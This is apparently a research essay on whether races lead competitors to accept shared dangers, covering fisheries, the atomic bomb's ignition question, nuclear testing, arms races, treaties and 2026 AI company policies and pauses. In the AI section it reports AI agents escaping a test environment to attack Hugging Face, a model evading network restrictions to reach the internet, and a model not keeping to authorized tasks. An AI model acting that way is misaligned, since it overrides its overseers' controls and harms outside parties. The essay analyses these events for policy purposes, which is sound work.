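Where a fleet-wide catch limit turned the season into a race, it reduced the shared risk of overfishing but made fishing more dangerous for each crew. Individual shares of the catch later made most fleets more careful about the weather, but they were not essential for protecting the fish. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* compares fisheries in Alaska, British Columbia and the US West Coast. In that comparison, stocks with only a fleet-wide limit also generally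 stayed within their targets, provided that the limit followed scientific advice and regulators enforced it. The comparison probably understates the benefits of individual shares, because nearly all the stocks in British Columbia already had them.

A firm collective limit can contain a shared danger even while competitors keep racing. In fishing, regulators can weigh the catch as boats land it, close the season when the total reaches the limit, and lower the limit the next year if they set it too high. A limit on a technology would be harder to set if nobody knew where the danger began, and the first mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

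## Did arms races make states accept risks borne by everyone?

The race for the atomic bomb is the historical case most like the models, because it had a feared rival, a great prize for coming first and a possible disaster for everyone. In 1942, physicists in the United States had to judge the risk that a bomb would set the air on fire and kill people in every country, a danger nobody had measured. Even in this case, it is hard to prove that the race made people less careful.

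### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues were studying whether the heat of an atomic bomb could set off a much larger explosion in heavy hydrogen. His colleague Edward Teller noticed that the same heat might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air's nitrogen or the sea's hydrogen. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that only some of the group took this seriously, but that Oppenheimer reported it to his superior, Arthur Compton. In his later account of their conversation, Compton remarked that it would be better to lose to the Nazis than take this risk.

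The physicist Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller then redid the calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and all three concluded there was no danger. Their report circulated at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but the government kept it secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

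The calculation tests whether a nuclear fire could spread through air, which requires each newly heated region to produce energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they collide and react. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows.

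Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that point would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and in a fireball that large the electrons would lose energy in another way, which would stop the reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of these results.

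The written report dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, so the physicists relied on earlier versions of the argument when they tested the bomb. The report is also more cautious than some later accounts. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition was simply impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

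### Where "three in a million" comes from

Bethe was answering a claim that Compton had set a limit of three chances in a million, the figure that Polborn uses. The claim goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who said Compton had told her this himself.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus adds that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Her figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original. The 1946 report contains neither figure, since it gives a ratio of energy losses to energy gains and not a probability of disaster.

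A strict limit on the calculated chance would also have offered less protection than it seems to. Suppose the limit is three in a million and a calculation meets it, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the true danger is one in a hundred. The possibility of a mistake alone adds a chance of 100 in a million, more than 30 times the limit. Ord argues that the chance of a major error should have been below 1%. He doubts that it was, because scientists at the same laboratory later made such an error in a calculation they had spent much longer on.

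### Did the race make the physicists less careful?

Fear of Germany made the Americans hurry. In June 1942, Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that its scientists were as capable as his own, which also supported his request for faster work. When Oppenheimer brought him the ignition problem, the two men decided to press ahead while calculating the danger.

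However, some of the world's best physicists examined the danger at once and concluded that it was zero or close to it. A team in the Armstrong model knowingly gives up some safety to improve its chance of winning. Physicists who believe that a danger does not exist are not making that trade, even if they believe it too readily. Compton's remark about the Nazis, if he meant it, suggests that a large enough shared danger would have stopped him.

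The clearer fault was that the scientists who checked the calculation wanted the bomb to work, and wartime secrecy ruled out any review by outsiders. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or had a separate group study the problem from the beginning. Either step would have occupied a few physicists briefly and hardly delayed a project of this size. Secrecy and confidence therefore explain the omission better than the need for speed does, though the Americans were secretive largely because they had enemies.

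German leaders faced a similar question. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction would be certain to stop, and getting no final answer. Hitler disliked the idea that the planet might burn. But Germany held back mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, so the case doesn't show a shared danger deterring a competitor.

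### The work went on without a rival

The dates provide a rough test of whether fear of a German bomb was the Americans' only reason to hurry. If it had been, they should have slowed down when that fear faded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, tells members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense |
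| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied intelligence mission, concludes that Germany has no bomb |
| December 1944 | The physicist Joseph Rotblat leaves the project |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test |

When the Americans tested the bomb, they ran whatever risk there was of igniting the atmosphere, even though Germany, their rival, had surrendered two months earlier. *Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others wanted to end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb.

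This is strong evidence that rivalry with Germany was not the whole explanation, but it does not rule out rivalry in general. Until Allied troops captured Germany's materials and scientists in the spring of 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not fully accept that Germany had no bomb. He also saw the Soviet Union as a rival, and Rotblat recalled him saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Arjun Makhijani, an American researcher on nuclear policy, reports that officials discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists.

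A bomb was also useful without a race because it could end the war with Japan sooner, whereas in Polborn's model a looser technology is useful only for beating rivals. By 1945 the physicists thought they had settled the question of ignition, so the end of the German threat gave them no obvious reason to reopen it. The last year of the project is therefore better evidence of why they kept up the pace than of how much danger they would accept.

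In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union by proposing to bring it in as a partner before the bomb was ready. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded President Roosevelt, but that Winston Churchill blocked the plan. Bohr's proposal would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the most important secrets.

### Fallout and the Castle Bravo test

Nuclear testing is a better example of a danger that governments knowingly spread to others. In 1947, Reines was already estimating at Los Alamos how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air (*Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*). From 1945 to 1980, five countries exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5% of the dose people receive from natural sources.

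The risk externality was very large. The United States had about 6% of the world's population in 1963, so if fallout had harmed everyone equally, an American government that counted only its own citizens would have ignored 94% of the harm. The real share was somewhat lower because more fallout landed in the northern hemisphere. Even the best policy for the two superpowers together would have ignored most of the harm, since they had about 13% of the world's people between them.

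The best evidence that competition drove nuclear testing is that the United States resumed testing only after the Soviet Union did. Both countries and Britain had stopped in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, at first underground and from April 1962 in the atmosphere too. If the United States had wanted to test regardless of what its rival did, it would have had no reason to wait. The superpowers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

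Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954, did the most immediate harm of any American test. It was the hydrogen bomb test with the lithium miscalculation that Polborn describes. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the yield at 15 megatons, when planners had expected 6. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. About 665 island residents, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat were overexposed to radiation, though none of them had any say in the test. One of the crew members died later that year.

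The United States was racing to build hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes American scientists as having "rushed" to produce usable designs. The race explains why the test took place in 1954, but it doesn't fully explain the error about lithium, which scientists under no time pressure could also have made.

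The race does not explain the decision to fire that morning either. *BRAVO Test* records that earlier forecasts had the fallout drifting north, away from the inhabited islands. By midnight the low-level winds had become light and variable, and forecasters downgraded the outlook to unfavorable. *The Bravo Accident* recounts that the task force moved its ships 50 miles further out and went ahead, having calculated that any debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the nearest inhabited atolls and would be harmless by then. The fallout arrived within hours. A day's delay would have given the Soviet Union almost no advantage, so the commanders' confidence in their forecast, and the fact that other people lived downwind, are more likely explanations than fear of losing the race.

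### False alarms and escaped anthrax

Early-warning systems created a danger for everyone, because a nuclear war started by mistake would have destroyed both rivals and harmed the rest of the world. In November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise entered the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had been in service for about a year signaled the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warning.

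Competition contributed directly to this danger. Missiles could cross the Arctic in about half an hour, and each side feared losing its weapons on the ground, so both wanted the option of firing before an attack arrived. A state that waited for proof would have been safer from false alarms but more exposed to a real attack. Both sides' systems added to the total danger. If, for illustration, the two together had three serious false alarms a year, and each alarm had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a war, the chance of an accidental war over 20 years would have been about 6%.

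The arms race put dangerous machinery on alert, but the alarms themselves had more ordinary causes, such as the loading of training data. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan traced many accidents and near accidents in the American nuclear forces to complicated systems and to organizations that protected their reputations instead of learning from mistakes.

The 1979 anthrax accident has a weaker connection to a race. That April, spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who investigated the outbreak in the early 1990s, found that most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow strip up to four kilometers downwind. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had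 started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

This risk fell on the people of Sverdlovsk rather than on the Soviet Union's rivals, because inhaled anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Soviet leaders apparently believed that the United States was secretly keeping its own biological weapons, so fear of a rival helps explain why the laboratory was making anthrax. The missing filter is not evidence that anyone cut precautions to get ahead. Secrecy made the outcome worse by keeping the cause from the public.

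### Are arms races followed by war?

Political scientists have counted cases to see how often arms races end badly. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965.

| Before the dispute | Disputes | Disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| No arms race | 71 | 3 (4%) |

Critics replied that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of enemies. In 1983, Paul Diehl counted each war once and defined a buildup as at least 8% annual growth in both sides' military spending for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a buildup led to war, and most wars had no buildup before them.

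Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in a series of studies that began in 1997. She reexamined disputes between major powers from 1816 to the early 1990s, using the measures that both sides had used. She found that mutual buildups did make a dispute more likely to become a war, even after she controlled for factors such as the balance of power. She also found that escalation was much less likely when the states had nuclear weapons.

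All these studies begin with disputes that have broken out, so they would miss an arms race that prevented a dispute by deterring one side. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), started instead with pairs of states that historians recognize as rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars between rivals more likely, which counts against the idea that a buildup usually keeps the peace.

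It is unclear how much arms races themselves contributed to war. Leaders who expect a war have good reason to arm, in which case the expectation of war causes the buildup. Hostility can also cause both the arms race and the war. Suppose that racing has no effect on the chance of war, that 60 of 100 bitter rivalries involve an arms race and each has a 20% chance of war, and that 10 of 100 mild rivalries involve one and each has a 2% chance. War would still follow 17% of the arms races but occur in only 7.5% of the rivalries without one. Comparing only rivals with one another reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link between arms races and war depends on how long a rivalry has lasted, which suggests that a history of hostility explains part of the link.

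These studies also test whether states that built more weapons were more likely to fight, not whether competition led them to accept a greater chance of an accident, which is what carelessness means in the models. War is a shared disaster for the states that fight it, but one side may also expect to win.

### When rivals held back

Cold War rivals made several agreements to limit what they built or tested. The table compares three of them.

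| Agreement | What it banned | Could a rival see a violation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban of 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Yes, mainly from fallout and shock waves | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union complied and tested underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | Rarely, because there were no inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
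| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 | Defending a whole country against long-range missiles | Mostly, from satellite pictures of radars and launch sites | It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

The National Security Archive describes how public anger over Castle Bravo created pressure to end testing. Each test added fallout, so one country's restraint reduced the danger even if others kept testing. That mattered because France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

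The signatories also gave up little under the treaty. They could still improve their weapons underground, and they carried out hundreds more tests there. They failed to agree on a complete ban partly because a small underground explosion is hard to distinguish from an earthquake. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Like the catch limits in fishing, the treaty was a firm rule that limited a shared danger without ending the competition.

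The Biological Weapons Convention lacked the means of detection that made the test ban work. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union built a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people, and the West learned its size only after a scientist defected in 1989. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress undermines pacing for the same reason.

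American behavior looked less like a race. President Nixon ended the country's offensive biological weapons program in 1969, three years before the treaty, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers worried that other countries could copy cheap biological weapons. The United States did not restart the program even when it publicly questioned the Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk in 1980. One-sided restraint would have been much harder to keep up if biological weapons had offered a large exclusive prize.

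The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, a less obvious source of danger. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival might fear that it was planning to strike first, and would want more missiles to get through the defense. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and they reduced this to one site each in 1974. Building a nationwide defense takes years and requires huge radars, so neither side could easily gain a decisive lead in secret. American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 that violated the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

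The treaty did not stop the wider arms race, and both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. For all three agreements, it is unclear how much restraint came from the treaty and how much from a prior judgment that the weapon or test was not worth having, since governments are more likely to give up what they value less.

### Fear, mistakes and domestic interests

Two states can enter an arms race even when neither wants to gain anything from the other. In what John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so the other responds and both end up no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Missiles, unlike fortifications, may alarm a state's neighbors even if it intends only to deter them.

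In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the gap between winning and losing drives competitors to take risks. A state that fears defeat can therefore behave just like one that wants victory, but their motives affect what could stop them. Evidence that a rival has peaceful aims can calm a frightened state but may encourage one that wants to conquer.

Both kinds of state depend on estimates of their rivals, and American estimates were repeatedly far too high. In the mid-1950s, intelligence officials expected the Soviet Union to field hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 M-4s, the bombers that had caused the most alarm, and it never built more than 93. Estimates from the late 1950s then predicted several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, but by 1961 the Soviet Union had only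 the four mentioned earlier. As with the German bomb, the United States was responding mostly to threats it had overestimated.

Mistakes of this kind show that better information could have slowed the race. They do not show that competition was unimportant, because people can fear an imagined rival as much as a real one. Better information would not have been enough on its own, because some of the people who made the estimates stood to gain from them. The US Air Force, which would receive most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers, while the Army and the Navy gave much lower ones. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its leaders knew, by the end of 1961, that they were ahead. Service rivalries, promises to voters and industrial jobs explain that decision better than the Soviet arsenal does.

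Secrecy made each of these pressures harder to resist. The islanders near Bikini and the people of Sverdlovsk could not object to a risk nobody had told them about. Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not weigh his reasons.

Few of these races had an exclusive prize. The atomic bomb came closest, because a country that had it alone could threaten every other. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it did not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe. Once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, coming second no longer meant defeat. If 100 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, a rival that goes from 1,000 to 2,000 gains little unless the extra 1,000 let it destroy those 100 first. Military planners feared such a strike, so the years when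 bombers and missiles seemed vulnerable to surprise attack were among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

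## Do AI developers behave as the models predict?

Many of the newest race models describe AI companies, so how those companies behave is the most direct test available. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies that let them be less cautious in response to rivals' actions. Later that year, both also stopped some of their work for safety reasons, which fits the simplest models less well. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and outsiders can check only part of it.

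### How exclusive is the prize?

No company has kept the technical lead for long since early 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023.

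Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all.

Those percentages depend on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. A score of 160 is 6.7% above a score of 150, but if Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the same lead would be 4%. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and mentions some evidence of this among open-weight models. The true lag of open-weight models may be longer than four months.

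More than one company has also done well commercially at the same time, which would not happen if one of them had won an exclusive prize. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan that same month because customers were using so much of its computing power.

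The argument that the prize is exclusive is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. If AI systems can design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a small lead could grow quickly. In Gan's scenario, at full speed, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to reach the end, because better systems speed up the research. A laboratory three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. But it would finish three months later, so the lead would last only if the leader kept accelerating or used its advantage to hold the rival back.

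Competitors act on the prize they expect, like the scientists who overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, rejects a race with a sole winner. Executives who expect a lasting lead have a reason to race now, even while the market rewards several companies.

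The lead can also change often in a dangerous contest, because in Polborn's model the danger depends on how much a slightly less careful competitor can take from its rivals. At the recent rate of change, a company that waits two months can easily lose first place on the index. The index doesn't measure how many customers the company would also lose, which we would need to know to apply the models.

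### Policies that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. The new policy removed that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can take more precautions when its lead is wider.

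OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a similar policy. In announcing the current version, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

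The clause seems to have remained in place into the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred to the April 2025 version on September 1.

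Both policies fit the prediction that a competitor has less reason for restraint when a rival will create the danger anyway. But OpenAI's conditions are stricter than that logic requires. A purely self-interested company would count only its own share of any extra harm, while the clause refers to the overall risk. If two companies both followed the clause, neither could weaken its safeguards, because each would have to wait for the other to do so first. The clause could still lead a careful company to lower its safeguards part of the way toward those of a careless rival. It only permits such a change, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one.

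### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September another model got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report based on the company's account.

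Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own, and wrote on August 31 that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later announced a delay to the pretraining of its next frontier model, the first stage of training, which comes before a model is trained for particular kinds of behavior.

| What the company held back | How long | What prompted it |
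|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training for models close to release, August | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold on November 18 | The model did not reliably keep to its authorized tasks |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

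OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirms the September pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The reason in the table comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report about internal tests.

These pauses are consistent with the basic prediction, since even the racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take some care. But the pauses count against models in which competitors choose a pace once and never change it, and fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can pause and restart.

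Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest to explain as the result of a simple race, because the company acted alone and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index.

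Under Gan's inputs, if one of three equal laboratories finished six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 30.9%, and its expected payoff would fall by about 4%. A self-interested laboratory would accept this loss only if the delay raised the chance of avoiding disaster by at least about 4% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 52%. The inputs are illustrative, so the real loss could be much larger or smaller.

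Anthropic has also made other sacrifices. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Earlier in the year, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, Amodei wrote that holding the model back probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

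All the training pauses were short, though, compared with the slowdown at a joint optimum. In Gan's scenario, the best common pace would lengthen an 18-month race to 69 months. A six-week pause is about 3% of that 51-month difference.

### Can private costs explain the pauses?

A company may stop dangerous work because an accident would hurt the company itself. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed incidents in which its models got past its controls, and the first incident had harmed another business. A second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. OpenAI also has legal duties, and its governance document from May explains how its practices line up with safety laws in California and the European Union. These are all risks to OpenAI itself, so the pauses don't show that it was weighing harm to its rivals or to the public.

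Liability alone is unlikely to ensure safety. Amodei argues that regulation is also needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the incentives "do not line up". A company can't pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave no courts to order payment.

Some of Anthropic's precautions also protect its business. One purpose of the six-week delay was to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could use the model without paying to train it, so better security helps Anthropic keep its lead and also helps keep a dangerous system away from criminals. The race models assume that safety lowers a competitor's chance of winning, which fits this kind of work poorly.

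Amodei describes a wider private benefit from safety practices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works as he describes, a careful company attracts better staff and faces less pressure to cut corners.

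Mowshowitz is skeptical because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may mislead other companies about how much these practices matter. He also thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety requires it to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

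Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the news came out, eleven days after they began trading. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the essay. The post also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

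A pause in training can also free computing power for paying customers. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with his staff. The shortage would reduce what OpenAI lost by pausing, but the company wrote in November that the September pause still came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. If all of that came out of research, it would lengthen Gan's 18-month race by about a month.

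These explanations overlap too much to separate. OpenAI's pauses came after the incidents, as we would expect whether the company feared harm to itself or to everyone. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so it is better evidence of concern about future harm. It is also harder to verify, since nobody outside the company saw the original date. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

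### Did rivals slow down?

Anthropic and Google kept releasing models while OpenAI's training was paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic released two more models on November 9, after deciding to delay the next one.

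Releases are a poor measure of whether rivals slowed, because they reflect training that finished earlier. A company that cut its research in September might still have new products to launch in November. The computing power each company devoted to training would be more direct evidence, but companies don't publish that from week to week.

Anthropic disclosed its delay on October 26, about a month after OpenAI stopped training, so it may have partly imitated OpenAI because slowing down felt safer once its main rival had. Amodei instead attributes the delay to a higher standard for the company's own work. OpenAI wrote in November that it can't tell whether its rivals keep comparable standards, which makes its own restraint harder to sustain.

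### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 the heads of several companies asked for a slower race. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal on September 9. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps and linked them to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
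- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also backed Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Trump rejected a slowdown.

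On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

This is roughly what a trust dilemma would produce. Competitors in one will hold back if their rivals do, so they should look for ways to observe one another. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. OpenAI had begun work with four outside groups by November 16, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz objects that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

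But competitors in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for joint restraint, since they too gain from an enforceable agreement to wait. So supporting a binding law doesn't show which dilemma the companies are in, and neither does signing an accord that leaves everyone free to race. Better evidence would be a company that, without a law, developed AI more slowly for as long as it could see its rivals doing the same.

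Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. Only the first reason depends on rivals. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his reluctance comes from the race.

### Do these proposals serve the companies in front?

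Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting a company that is winning, and was then preparing to sell shares, decide how fast the industry should go. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that costly rules would let established companies write the law and keep others out. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to shut out China.

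The models partly support this view. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead with less effort and less danger. A leader that cared only about profit might therefore propose the same rule as one that cared only about safety.

The details of Amodei's second essay are mixed evidence. He wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to leave liability intact, which would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits. He also wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. That wait is longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch's index and would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it could give laggards time to catch up. But a leader could still sell the model in the meantime, and Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

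## Which changes to the prize, the rules or the liability reduce the danger?

Outside evaluators and voluntary accords leave a company's reward for speed largely unchanged. Most remedies economists have modeled would either shrink that reward or increase the penalty for carelessness. As before, the probabilities illustrate incentives and are not forecasts.

### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, competitors promise that the winner will give away a large part of any enormous profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this for AI companies in 2020, mainly for reasons of fairness. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make a race safer.

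The clause lowers enmity, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. If the winner gives away a share t of the prize, competitors behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t) / (1 − t·w)

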